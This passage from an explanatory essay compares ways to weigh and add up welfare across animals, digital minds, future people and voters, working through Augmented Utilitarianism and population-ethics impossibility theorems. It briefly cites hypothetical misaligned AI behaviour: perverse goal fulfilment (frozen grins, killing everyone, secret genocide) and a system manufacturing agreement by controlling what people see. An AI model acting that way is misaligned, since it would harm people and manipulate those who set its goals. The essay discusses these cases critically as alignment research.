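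Two adjustments followed. Some animals see a light flickering at speeds where humans see a steady glow, which might mean that they have more experience in each second. The team gave this idea partial weight. It also multiplied each range by its estimate of the probability that the species is sentient, or able to feel anything at all. With humans at 1, the results were:

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
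|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The upper figure for chickens is more than 400 times the lower one. Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders. It finds it implausible that bees should outrank salmon, but it saw no principled way to correct the result. It is more confident in broader claims. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it is 65% sure that the ranges for pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are within a factor of ten of the human range. The philosopher Bob Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, concludes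 that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much weaker than people can.

The reasoning is that human abilities seem to add more to the variety of feelings than to their strength. Being able to plan for retirement, for example, probably doesn't make a burn hurt much more. But the estimates are too wide to settle the council's choice. They don't include dogs, and if Ben's dog resembled a pig, the median of 0.515 would favour plan C, but the interval around it also includes values that would not.

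### Whether the traits measure intensity

Many of the traits overlap. *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities’ Moral Weights project* points out that a pig gets separate credit for behaviour resembling anxiety, fear, depression and panic, although an animal that shows one of these probably shows the others. The project had built a model that grouped related traits, but left it out of the final estimates. Fischer accepts the criticism, but adds that if the traits relevant to intensity do cluster, this is some evidence that species differ less than people think. But using any of the traits to estimate intensity also requires assuming that similar behaviour means feelings of similar strength, even in an animal with a thousandth of the neurons.

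Black soldier flies are a hard test for that assumption. They have about 100,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human, yet they score positively on 12 of 46 traits, including depression-like behaviour. We could conclude that flies may suffer, or that these traits are poor signs of suffering. How far we should shift towards each conclusion depends on what we believed before. The critique starts with a 20% chance that depression-like behaviour indicates sentience and a 0.01% chance that flies are sentient. Suppose the behaviour is either a perfect sign, shown by all sentient species and no others, or a worthless one, shown by half of sentient species and half of the rest. Suppose too that the two starting beliefs are independent. Learning that flies show the behaviour then raises the chance that they are sentient to only 0.015%, and cuts the chance that the sign works from 20% to 0.005%.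 Someone who started with a 20% chance that flies are sentient would end at 27%, and would still give the sign a 9% chance of working.

Fischer replies that 0.01% is probably overconfident, given how poorly anyone understands consciousness. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for going below 1% for the invertebrates it studied. But even a starting probability of 1% cuts the chance that the sign works to about 0.5%. We would lose less confidence in a sign that was supposed to be only fairly reliable than in one that was supposed to be perfect, but the critic is right that a surprising score should lower our trust in the scoring.

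The obvious alternative is to count neurons, which would heavily favour humans over small animals. Fischer asks why we should think that neuron counts track the intensity of pain. In the discussion of *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, a philosopher of consciousness who was briefly an intern on the project writes that they can't think of any philosopher or scientist who holds that more neurons make experiences more intense. The critic answers that hardly anyone outside effective altruism, the movement for which the project did its research, has asked how to compare pain across species. Both are probably right, and because few specialists have studied the question, there is little basis for confidence in either method.

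*Near and Dear?* goes further, arguing that species very distant from humans probably either lack the capacity for emotion or have one that current methods cannot detect, and that most invertebrates therefore need a different concept of welfare. These two possibilities have different consequences for an ethics of experience. If a silkworm feels nothing, there is nothing to evaluate, but if it has feelings that nobody can detect, they count as much as they would if we could detect them.

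Other critics reject hedonism. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of welfare and welfare range estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories, so using another theory would probably change the estimated differences by less than a factor of ten. Experience-based evaluators already accept that experience is what counts, so they can set the objection to hedonism aside.

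The evaluators' own loyalties are harder to set aside. *Someone should commission new moral weights work in the next year* objects that animal welfare campaigners led the project, and calls for another team to start more or less from scratch. The bias could also favor humans, because everyone who might join such a team is human. A second team would be worth paying for, especially if it chose its traits and weights before seeing how each species scored.

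### One chicken in two units

Even an unbiased team would have to average over its uncertainty, and the result depends on the unit it uses. Suppose a chicken's experience counts either 0.01 times as much as a human's or the same, with equal probability.

| Possibility | Human, in human units | Chicken, in human units | Human, in chicken units | Chicken, in chicken units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken counts for a hundredth | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
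| Chicken counts equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | **0.505** | **50.5** | 1 |

In human units, a chicken is worth 0.505 of a human. In chicken units, a human is worth 50.5 chickens, so a chicken is worth about 0.02 of a human. If a charity can prevent equivalent injuries to either ten chickens or one person, it should help the chickens under the first calculation, because they are worth 5.05 humans, and the person under the second, because the person is worth more than ten chickens. The calculations give opposite answers for any number of chickens from 2 to 50.

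Each row of the table gives the same ratio in both units, but the amounts differ. In chicken units, the human's value is a hundred times larger in the first possibility than in the second, so the first dominates the average. In human units, the chicken's value is a hundred times larger in the second possibility than in the first, so the second dominates. Averaging ratios therefore involves a hidden assumption about how much is at stake in each possibility.

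The two-envelopes problem is a similar puzzle. You pick one of two envelopes, knowing that one holds twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half or double your amount, which averages to 1.25 times as much. By this argument you should switch, and then switch back for the same reason. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* explains the mistake with envelopes holding $10 and $20. "Your amount" is $20 if you would lose by switching and $10 if you would gain, so the possible loss and the possible gain are both $10.

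Brian Tomasik applied the puzzle to animals in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. He thinks it can be solved when we are unsure only about facts. If happiness were the firing rate of certain neurons, and we knew the human rate but not the elephant's, we could average the possible elephant rates in firings per second. But two people may agree on every fact about a chicken's brain and still disagree about whether pain matters as much in a creature that cannot dread the future. These are two moral views, each with its own utility function. Multiplying all of one view's utilities by 1,000 would not change what that view recommends, but it would greatly change the average of the two views. Tomasik points out that this is the problem of interpersonal comparison again, with moral views in place of people.

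He prefers to imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its probability, and the factions bargain over how to spend the money. The charity might then spend half its budget on chickens and half on people. Another option is range normalisation, which puts each view on a scale from 0 to 1. In the charity's case, this produces an exact tie between ten chickens and one person, whichever unit the charity starts with, so a chicken counts as a tenth of a human, the geometric mean of 0.01 and 1. But the method gives odd results in other cases. Tomasik notes that under this method, someone torn between egoism and concern for all animals should probably be selfish, since improving one life is much easier than making the same proportional improvement to billions.

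Defenders of the welfare ranges prefer to fix the human value at 1. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues that we understand welfare from our own experience. A pinprick hurts a person just as much whatever scientists discover about neurons, so their discoveries should change our estimate for the chicken and not the human value. On this view, 0.505 is the right average and the calculation in chicken units is a mistake.

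Commenters on *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* object with a story about two spaceships. A human and an alien each have a friend drifting away, and they can rescue only one of the two friends. Each knows nothing about the other's species and assigns a 25% chance that its members have a tenth as many neurons as their own, a 50% chance that they have the same number, and a 25% chance that they have ten times as many. Both assume that moral worth is proportional to the number of neurons, so each calculates that the other's friend is worth 3.025 times as much as their own on average, and each wants to save the other's friend. One reply is that each has evidence from their own experience that the other lacks. The commenters answer that someone who reasons this way should first have set probabilities for how intense human experience might turn out to be, then updated them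 after having some, and that nobody has tried to do this.

Fixing the human value is still reasonable for a council or a health ministry, which has human ratings and wants to know where a chicken would fall among them. But the choice of unit can greatly change the average. Fischer says that a 20% credence that animals have a welfare range of zero would come nowhere near cutting the estimates tenfold. In human units it lowers the average by only 20%, but in chicken units it would make the average value of a human infinite. A charity that uses the average should state the unit and report the weight at which its decision changes, which is a tenth of a human's when choosing between ten chickens and one person.

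### Digital minds

The trait method is even less reliable for machines. Similar behaviour is evidence of similar feelings in animals partly because they share ancestors and much of their neural anatomy with us. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* therefore warns against simply extending the method to non-biological systems. A chatbot can also type a 7 when the council asks about its day, but its 7 is much weaker evidence of an experience than Ana's, because it learned to write from people who have experiences.

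If machines come to have experiences, they could dominate the result of a procedure designed for people. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), describe minds that would gain far more from a given amount of resources than any human could. A digital mind might feel pleasures and pains beyond the human range. It might also run faster, and at a thousand times human speed it would have a year's worth of experience in less than nine hours. Anyone who adds up experiences would then have reason to give such minds most of the available resources.

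Copying affects each aggregation rule differently. Suppose a program on the council's server really feels one point better under plan C than under A. A's lead is 2 points, so three copies are enough to give C the highest total. If each copy has its own feelings, a supporter of the sum has to accept this result, because three beings who each feel better gain three times as much as one. In a vote between the two plans, C beats A by two votes to one, with Ben and Chloe against Ana. Anyone could reverse that result by running two copies of a program that prefers A, which would be ballot-stuffing even if every copy were sincere. Copying doesn't change the lowest rating, but if the council chose by lowest rating, a single miserable program could decide the outcome. A council that admits digital residents would have to limit copying or stop giving each new copy an equal vote.

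No one knows whether any present AI system belongs in the count. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) say in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that consciousness in artificial systems cannot be verified at all. They describe a 2023 assessment in which Butlin and colleagues compared AI systems with indicators drawn from six leading theories of consciousness. No system met the criteria, but future ones plausibly could. The systems assessed were much less capable than today's, and the verdict depends on which of the theories is right.

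The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whose argument Pasandi and Pasandi also summarise, takes the precautionary position that we should widen the circle of moral concern when there is serious uncertainty about who belongs in it. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*. They presume that AI systems are not conscious until somebody shows otherwise, and put human interests first when they conflict with those of AI systems. They worry that operators might hesitate to shut down a dangerous system, and that companies might blame their software for accidents. They also call humans the only arbiters of AI status. That is true for now, but humans are also the only arbiters of a dog's status, and having the power to decide does not justify deciding in one's own favour. The priority for humans therefore needs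 a separate defence.

The two positions conflict less when a measure requires little sacrifice. A company could avoid building systems that might suffer for no purpose, with little loss to anybody. Taking a dialysis place from a patient to fund a computer program's comfort would require much stronger evidence than anyone has.

Pasandi and Pasandi would look at people's relationships with AI systems instead of the systems' inner states. They cite research in which users' mental health deteriorated after the company behind Replika, a companion app, changed the app's personality. An experience-based evaluator should count that harm to the users, but doing so doesn't settle whether Replika has experiences of its own.

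### Future people

The people who will live on the street in 2100 will presumably have feelings much like ours, but nobody can observe or consult them yet, and every possible proxy has an interest in spending the money now. In Wales, a 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies but cannot overrule them. The council could do something similar on a small scale by asking two members of a citizens' panel to argue as residents of 2100, using a forecaster's account of the climate and the housing stock. The two members would still be guessing, but they would be responsible for raising objections on behalf of future residents.

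Present evaluators have some sound reasons to give less weight to later benefits. The street may no longer exist, so the council should multiply a benefit in 2100 by the probability that anyone will be there to enjoy it. Future residents may also be richer, which is a reason to discount money but not ratings of experience, since the ratings already account for that wealth.

Discounting an experience merely because it comes later is much harder to defend. At 3% a year, a day of pain a century from now counts about a nineteenth as much as the same day today, although it will hurt just as much. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that this practice was ethically indefensible and came from weakness of imagination. A proxy has to rely on imagination, so he can discount later experiences without using a formula. For example, the taxpayer who shuddered at the thought of dialysis may feel very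 little when he pictures a patient on it in 2100.

The council's choice may also determine who the future residents are. If plan A brings new flats, some children will grow up there who would not have been born under plan C, and no one can ask whether C would have been better for them. If the number of people also differs between plans, the council needs a rule for comparing populations of different sizes, and impossibility theorems show that there are limits to what any such rule can achieve.

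Future residents' tastes are the hardest thing to predict, since even living people are bad at predicting their own. A proxy can be fairly sure that residents in 2100 will dislike flooded basements, but much less sure whether they will want parking.

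## Augmented Utilitarianism, worked through and tested

So far the council has chosen its evaluator, scale, rule and proxies one at a time. In 2019 Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester, two researchers in the Netherlands, proposed Augmented Utilitarianism, a procedure that makes most of these choices together. It produces an ethical goal function, which is a utility function that a society writes for an AI system to maximise. Members of the society are both the experiencers and the evaluators. They live through a simulation of an event, either in their imagination or using a film or virtual-reality headset, and their reactions determine its value.

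### Why the evaluators' feelings go in

Aliman and Kester start from the worry that an AI system might carry out an instruction literally, with disastrous results. Researchers call this perverse instantiation. In Nick Bostrom's example, a system whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a system meant to make all people happy that kills everybody, because then nobody is unhappy.

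Part of the trouble is a poor description of the goal. Aliman and Kester would replace happiness with a broader psychological measure such as PERMA, which covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. But they argue that a better measure is not enough, because a system meant to make all people flourish could carry out a secret genocide until the few people left, unaware of it, all flourish.

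Aliman and Kester blame this on what they call the perspectival fallacy. The people who write the goal count only the well-being of whoever is alive at the end, as if watching from a great distance. They then call the result perverse because of their own present feelings, which they left out of the function. Aliman and Kester propose including those feelings. Today's evaluators would watch a film of the genocide with horror, so the function would give it a very low value.

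This is useful advice for an engineer, because a system can't account for a reaction that nobody has written down. It is less convincing as ethics. An ordinary sum of well-being already counts heavily against killing people who would have had good lives, because the total loses their happiness. The secret genocide scores well only if the goal is a high average, or a world in which nobody is unhappy. And the genocide is wrong because of what happens to the victims, who would suffer just as much if propaganda had taught the viewers to enjoy the film.

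### One person's function

Classical utilitarianism gives a value U(s′) to an outcome s′. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, replace this with U_x(s, a, s′), where x is the person judging, s is the starting situation and a is the action. Suppose Ana ends up in a comfortable care home. If the function depends only on where she lives now, it gives the same value whether she chose to move or the council evicted her. U_x(s, a, s′) can give the two cases different values.

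The extra terms come from psychology. According to Schein and Gray's theory of dyadic morality, people condemn an act more strongly the more they see it as an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim, so the agent, the act and the victim all affect the judgement. Aliman and Kester add that it also depends on the judge's body, surroundings and past. Their formula works in two steps:

M = m_x(event, body, past, surroundings)

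U_x = v_x(M)

The event is the whole change from s through a to s′. M is the state of mind it produces in x, given x's bodily feelings, past experience and sensory input. Then v_x turns that state of mind into a number, such as a 3 for the taxpayer's shudder at dialysis. Aliman and Kester leave v_x almost undefined, although all the problems of comparing different people's scales begin with it.

They also give a security argument for including more information. If a function leaves out something that people care about, an attacker can look for two events that it scores alike but people judge very differently, such as Ana's move and her eviction. The argument is sound, but it does not show which information ought to count. For example, a victim's skin colour changes some people's judgements. A function that left it out would be a better guide to action, even though it would model those people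 less accurately.

### Four steps to a shared function

Nobody could watch a film of every possible event, so Aliman and Kester propose an approximation in four steps:

1. The society agrees on how it will later check whether the function works, for example by tracking how satisfied people are with the AI system.
2. It agrees on a list of measurable parameters that may count. They can be emotional, cultural, social or legal.
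3. Each person builds a personal function from the parameters that they consider relevant to well-being.
4. The society adds the personal functions together.

The result is

U_Total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a cluster of parameters that rise and fall together, such as the number of lorries and the level of noise. The function fᵢⁿ describes how person n values different levels of that cluster, and may be a straight line or a curve. The weight wᵢⁿ is the importance that person n gives the cluster, and each person's weights add up to 1. The society can forbid some actions by law whatever their score, and it repeats the whole exercise at regular intervals, as with elections. A panel of experts may stand in for the public.

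Aliman and Kester point out that people don't have to agree on their preferences or weights, only on the list of parameters, the method of aggregation and the final check. But those three things include many of the questions people disagree about most. If the list has no parameter for animal suffering, for instance, a person who cares about it can't give it any weight.

The simulations are also no longer used. The weights people enter are their opinions about what matters, and the formula doesn't require them to have experienced anything first.

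### How Ana can change the result

Suppose the council wants software to control the traffic lights on the street. The software can hold traffic back (P) or keep it moving (Q). On a scale from 0 to 1, P scores 0.8 for quiet and 0.2 for short journeys, and Q scores 0.3 for quiet and 0.9 for short journeys. At first, all three residents use these scores as they are and differ only in their weights.

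| Resident | Weight on quiet | Weight on journeys | Value of P | Value of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 1.56 | **1.74** |

Q wins until Ana doubles her function for quiet, which raises P's 0.8 to 1.6 and Q's 0.3 to 0.6. Her weights still add up to 1, but her value for P rises to 1.46 and her value for Q to only 0.63, so P now wins by 2.28 to 2.01. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 controls how each person divides their influence among the parameters, but not how much influence they have.

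The council could require every function to run from 0 to 1, which would rule out doubling. But like other kinds of normalisation, this would treat Ana, who is at home all day, as if she had no more at stake than Ben. It also wouldn't quite equalise influence. Ana could report that quiet is worth nothing to her up to a score of 0.3 and that its value then rises evenly to 1. This is a convex function, which Aliman and Kester allow, and it puts P ahead by 1.48 to 1.47. The council can't tell from the curve whether she really can't sleep unless the street is fairly quiet or has worked out which curve makes P win.

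### Adding up what viewers feel

The simulations return when the society tests its function before putting the AI system to use. Viewers experience a film, an audio story or a virtual scene of a future event, and researchers estimate their instant utility throughout. Aliman and Kester add up the results:

U_TotalAS(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt, from t₀ to T

Here Iₙ(t) is how pleasant or unpleasant viewer n's feelings are at time t, and the simulation runs from t₀ to T. The formula resembles the total utility of Kahneman and colleagues, but Aliman and Kester add up feelings over the length of the film rather than the length of the episode itself.

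A longer film therefore counts for more. If viewers feel +2 on average during a five-minute film of one plan, that plan scores 10 points per viewer. If they feel only +1.5 during an eight-minute film of another, it scores 12. Whoever edits the films could use this to skew the result, since cutting an unpleasant film to half its length roughly halves how bad the event appears. Making all the films equally long would prevent that, but then ten years of traffic noise might count no more than one noisy afternoon. The council could multiply viewers' average feeling by how long the event would last in real life, though people who have heard the noise for five minutes don't know how it feels after five years.

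How an event feels to watch can also differ from how good the event is. Most people would wince at a film of a successful hip operation, and many would enjoy a well-made film about a bank robbery.

A bigger problem is that the formula has no term for the people in the simulation, who count only if they are also watching it. Suppose 100 people watch a ten-minute simulation in which a town drives out ten of them. The other ninety dislike the ten and feel +1 throughout, while the ten feel −8. Over ten minutes the total is 900 − 800, or +100, so the expulsion passes the test. If it really happened, the ten might be miserable for years, while the ninety would soon find other things to enjoy. Even with kinder viewers, the feelings of a large enough audience can outweigh any effect on the people whose lives change.

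Aliman and Kester are more cautious about this number than you would expect from the formula. They call it a "potential constituent of future well-being" and want a second check once the system is in use. The simulations would be more useful if viewers predicted how someone else would feel. The council could show Ben a week in Ana's flat under plan B and ask how he thinks she would feel, then compare his answer with those of housebound people who already live on such a street. Ben's own mood during the film would matter only to the extent that it improved his prediction.

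### Other people's opinions counted as welfare

A personal function in this scheme can include both what is good for its owner and what its owner thinks is right, because Aliman and Kester ask each person to choose what they consider relevant for well-being without separating their own well-being from everyone else's. This does no harm if the society only wants to know what people think, but if it treats the total as a measure of welfare, some people's interests count more than once.

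Plans A and B had totals of 17 and 14. Suppose Ben has four cousins in another town, and each would rate B one point higher than A because Ben prefers it. If the council adds their ratings, B gains four points on A and overtakes it. Ben's own gain from B is 2 points, but it now contributes 6 to the result, only because his cousins side with him. If the cousins would really be happier with B, a hedonist should count that happiness. If they just think Ben ought to get his way, their points don't describe anyone's experience.

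The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to utilitarianism in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets for himself, from external ones, about what other people get. Suppose people who never swim support a new swimming pool because they admire swimmers. If the town counts their support, each swimmer benefits from other people's preferences as well as his own. Dworkin thought external preferences corrupt the calculation even when they are generous, and that hostile ones are worse, because a racist majority's wish for a minority to have less would count as a reason for giving it less.

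John Harsanyi, also writing in 1977, wanted to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it can't require us to help one person hurt another.

Either remedy would change Augmented Utilitarianism a great deal. Dworkin's would remove most of the onlookers' reactions, which largely make up the framework. Harsanyi's would keep the reactions of kind onlookers, but somebody would have to decide which preferences are malicious, and the ninety neighbours may say they are worried about house prices. Aliman and Kester's legal constraints could also forbid the expulsion if the law already protects the ten.

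The simplest fix is to keep everyone's opinions about the plans, including the cousins', separate from the ratings of how each plan feels, as the council should already do for Ana. The opinions are a kind of vote, and nobody should treat their total as a measure of happiness.

### Populations of different sizes

Aliman and Kester also claim that their framework escapes a difficulty in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The difficulty starts with Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one population has 10 billion people with a very high welfare of 90 each, and another has 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each. Total welfare is 900 billion in the first and 1,000 billion in the second, so the second ranks higher by total welfare, which most people find hard to believe.

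Ranking populations by average welfare avoids this but has absurd results of its own. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 90. Adding a thousand people at 80 lowers the average to about 80.1, while adding one person in torment, at −10, lowers it only to about 80.9. So by this rule, adding the tormented person is better than adding a thousand people with excellent lives.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that the trouble is general. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives an informal list of six conclusions and reports that every complete ranking of populations implies at least one of them:

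| Conclusion | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Repugnant | For any very happy population, a much larger one with lives barely worth living is better |
| Sadistic | Adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living |
| Very anti-egalitarian | A population can be better than a perfectly equal one of the same size despite having less happiness and more inequality |
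| Anti-dominance | A population can be better than another of the same size although everyone in it is worse off |
| Anti-addition | It can be bad to add a group of people, yet better to add a larger and worse-off group |
| Extreme priority | No number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's fall from just above zero to just below it |

Eckersley also presents a simpler theorem of Arrhenius's, which shows how the conflict arises. It has four conditions, all subject to other things being equal:

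- **Quality:** some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, slightly above that of the badly off.
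- **Egalitarian dominance:** of two equal populations of the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.

Suppose the very happy population from the first condition is 10 billion people at welfare 90. Raising them to 91 and adding 1,000 billion people at 1 makes things no worse, by dominance addition. Moving all 1,010 billion people to 2 also makes things no worse, by inequality aversion, if we have added enough people. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is an improvement, by egalitarian dominance, so the population at 3 is better than the original one. But 3 is still a very low welfare, and the quality condition requires the original population to be at least as good, so the conditions cannot all hold.

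The council will never have to choose between planets, but Eckersley argues that the same tensions affect smaller decisions, such as how a medical system divides its money between longer lives, better lives and fertility. He says the theorems also apply to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and to any AI system that maximises them.

### Whether evaluators' feelings help

Aliman and Kester rely on an earlier article of theirs for the claim that this kind of theorem does not apply to their framework. They argue that people judge a change from their current situation. We recoil from exchanging a small happy population for a huge one with poor lives. But people who already lived in the huge population might recoil from a policy that led to the small one, because getting there could involve a genocide. No single ranking of the two populations captures both reactions.

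They are right that the theorem, as stated, concerns a single ranking of populations. Their framework has no such ranking, because a population's value also depends on how it came about and who is judging. But they have dropped a requirement of the theorem without showing that anyone can meet its conditions together.

The conflict returns once we fix the evaluator and the starting point. Suppose Chloe watches four films this afternoon about people settling an empty planet, and nobody dies in any of them. The films show the four populations from the proof and differ only in how many people live on the planet and how well they live. Chloe gives each film a number. A ranking by numbers can't be circular, so hers must violate at least one of the four conditions. U_Total also gives each event a single number, so it must violate at least one too.

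The condition she violates may depend on what she can imagine. She can picture a happy person's life falling from 91 to 2, but probably not a trillion people each gaining one point. She might therefore reject inequality aversion, while a classical utilitarian would reject the quality condition. Her choice could be defensible, but the difficulty of picturing a trillion people would have led her to it without her noticing.

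Other evaluators will make different choices. If Ana prefers the small happy population and Ben the large one, the sum favors whoever has the larger numbers, and either could win by doubling their own function. The future inhabitants have no say. Eckersley mentions a similar worry about AI systems that learn their goals by pooling the preferences of existing people, which could amount to a "dictatorship of the present".

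Eckersley doubts that learning goals from people avoids the theorems, because people's choices between pairs of outcomes contain the same conflicts. He proposes letting the system treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank. He proves that at least two comparisons in the cycle must then stay open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. When the system reaches an open comparison, it could do nothing, ask a person or pick at random, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. But a system that stops to ask at least shows people where the conflict is, which U_Total does not.

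### Whether a sum can be neutral

A later account, *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022), puts more emphasis on what the framework leaves open. It presents Augmented Utilitarianism as descriptive, meaning that it concerns how people actually judge and does not tell them what they ought to do. The framework is an "empty structured scaffold", which users fill in with whatever they consider important about the perceiver, the agent, the action and the patient (whoever the action affects). They could fill it in with virtue ethics, a set of duties, legal rules or the United Nations' development goals.

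They also stress that people must be able to update the models, because anyone's moral views might be wrong. They argue that AI systems, as of 2022, could not create explanations or invent new moral options, so the system makes no moral judgement of its own and only acts on a model that people have written. This division of labour doesn't depend on those limits, because a system that reasoned well about ethics would still need somebody's authority to decide.

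Updating has limits too. Aliman and Kester recall an example from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, in which the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A society that revises its goal function once a year could also learn too late that it should have changed course, and the harm could be more serious. Updating also lets an AI system's behaviour influence its future goals. In 2019 Aliman and Kester hoped that a system promoting well-being would make people's moral judgements more alike over time. That may be harmless if people come to agree because they are all doing well, but a system could also produce agreement by controlling what they see.

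The formula for U_Total is not neutral, because someone has chosen to add the personal functions together. In the street example, the council would choose plan A by the sum, C by the highest minimum and B by majority vote, and no study of how the residents think can show which method it should use. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) distinguishes facts about people's values from the ethical principles used to judge actions. A utilitarian principle permits an action only if the agent can rationally believe that it creates at least as much utility as any other ethical action available. Facts about people's values can show whether an action passes that test, but not whether to adopt the test.

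In their first paper, Aliman and Kester wrote that the framework identifies what a society should want an agent to do "if this society wants to maximize expected utility". Given that condition, the claim to neutrality is fair, as it would be for an accountant who explains how to pay less tax. But the society still has to decide whether to maximise a sum, whose functions to include and how to measure success. The framework also has its own commitments. Under it, classical utilitarian functions count as unsafe for high-stakes decisions, and Gros (2024) presents it as a way to minimise harm, which is a moral aim.

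### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy (2019) would avoid choosing a rule for combining people's values by not combining them. *Personal Universes* proposes that a very capable AI system give each person a separate simulated world and keep adjusting it to what that person wants. Ana could have a silent street and Ben a busy one, and nobody would have to compromise. The other characters would have no consciousness, so a user could be a king, a slave or a villain without hurting anyone. Yampolskiy assumes that researchers will have solved the problem of finding out what each person values, and he thinks his proposal removes the hardest part of what remains.

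A simulated universe works for preferences about one's own surroundings. But Chloe may want her real baby to grow up happy, and a convincing imitation of a happy child would not give her that. Yampolskiy suggests making users forget that they are in a simulation, which would hide her loss from her. A strict hedonist could accept this, but most people who refuse Nozick's experience machine would refuse it too. Yampolskiy also lets people share a universe if they accept common values, with a "divorce" option, but they would then have to combine their preferences again.

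Yampolskiy himself lists other weaknesses. Some people have extreme preferences about how others live and might try to sabotage other people's worlds. Somebody has to protect the physical world in which the computers run and divide the computing power among the users. Dividing the power is also an aggregation problem, because if Ana's world needs twice as much power as Ben's to make her equally happy, the system must decide whether she gets it. And if the characters turn out to have feelings after all, the victims in every villain's universe would really suffer.

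### Trials with self-driving cars

Researchers have begun to test parts of Augmented Utilitarianism on automated vehicles. A few people other than its originators have also taken up the idea. Reed Mobility (2023) reports a 2021 proposal by Reed and colleagues to require self-driving systems to follow ethical goal functions.

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) ran the most complete trial, reported in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, and dropped two who failed attention checks. Each participant read 24 descriptions of unavoidable dilemmas and chose one of two actions for the car, or neither. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had already lived, legality and environmental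 damage. Gros and colleagues then used the choices to estimate how much weight participants gave each factor.

The goal function has two stages. If one action causes serious injury or death and the other causes at most a minor injury, the car takes the less harmful action regardless of other factors. Otherwise, the car compares weighted scores, using one set of weights for life-threatening cases and another for the rest. When tested on answers not used to fit them, the models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with about 50% for guessing.

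This shows that someone can build an ethical goal function from real answers, but it tests little of the procedure from 2019. Participants read text instead of experiencing simulations, and nobody measured how they felt. Gros and colleagues estimated one set of weights from the pooled answers instead of adding up personal functions. The first-stage rule came from a pilot study, and the main experiment could not test it because no dilemma offered a choice between serious and minor harm.

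The participants' choices also conflicted with some of their stated principles. Several were uncomfortable about taking a victim's age into account, and 12% said a car should never do so, yet age clearly affected what people chose. A goal function estimated from choices will include that preference even if the people who have it would reject it on reflection.

How researchers present a dilemma also affects which moral considerations people treat as important. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed simple drawings of traffic dilemmas to 103 people and animated versions to 101 others, nearly all of them students or young graduates. Participants rated the relevance of each consideration from 1 to 5. In low-risk scenes, protecting the car from damage scored 3.8 with drawings but only about 3.1 with animations. In high-risk scenes, a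 pedestrian's responsibility for the danger scored 3.1 with drawings and 3.6 with animations. The two groups took part about a year apart, so the format may not explain all of the difference. Gros (2026) brings these trials together in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, and concludes that more immersive formats lead people to focus more on outcomes.

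The researchers chose animation over virtual reality so that people would watch as impartial observers rather than take the place of the driver or the pedestrian. That is a reasonable way to collect moral judgements, but it fits poorly with the original proposal, in which evaluators immerse themselves in events and a detached view causes the perspectival fallacy.

Even these students agreed little, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Researchers usually require at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues reply that people legitimately differ about ethics. That is true, but a single set of weights doesn't show how they differ and, like an average in a value set, may match nobody's view. They suggest looking for groups of like-minded people and giving each group its own goal function, but leave open whose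 function a car should follow when the groups disagree.

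## How AI models trained on human ratings combine them

A society that used Augmented Utilitarianism would see the formula that adds up its members' functions. Companies that train chatbots on human judgements also combine many people's views, but their formula is part of the training procedure, and they may never have thought of it as a choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on people's preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions.

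### From comparisons to a reward

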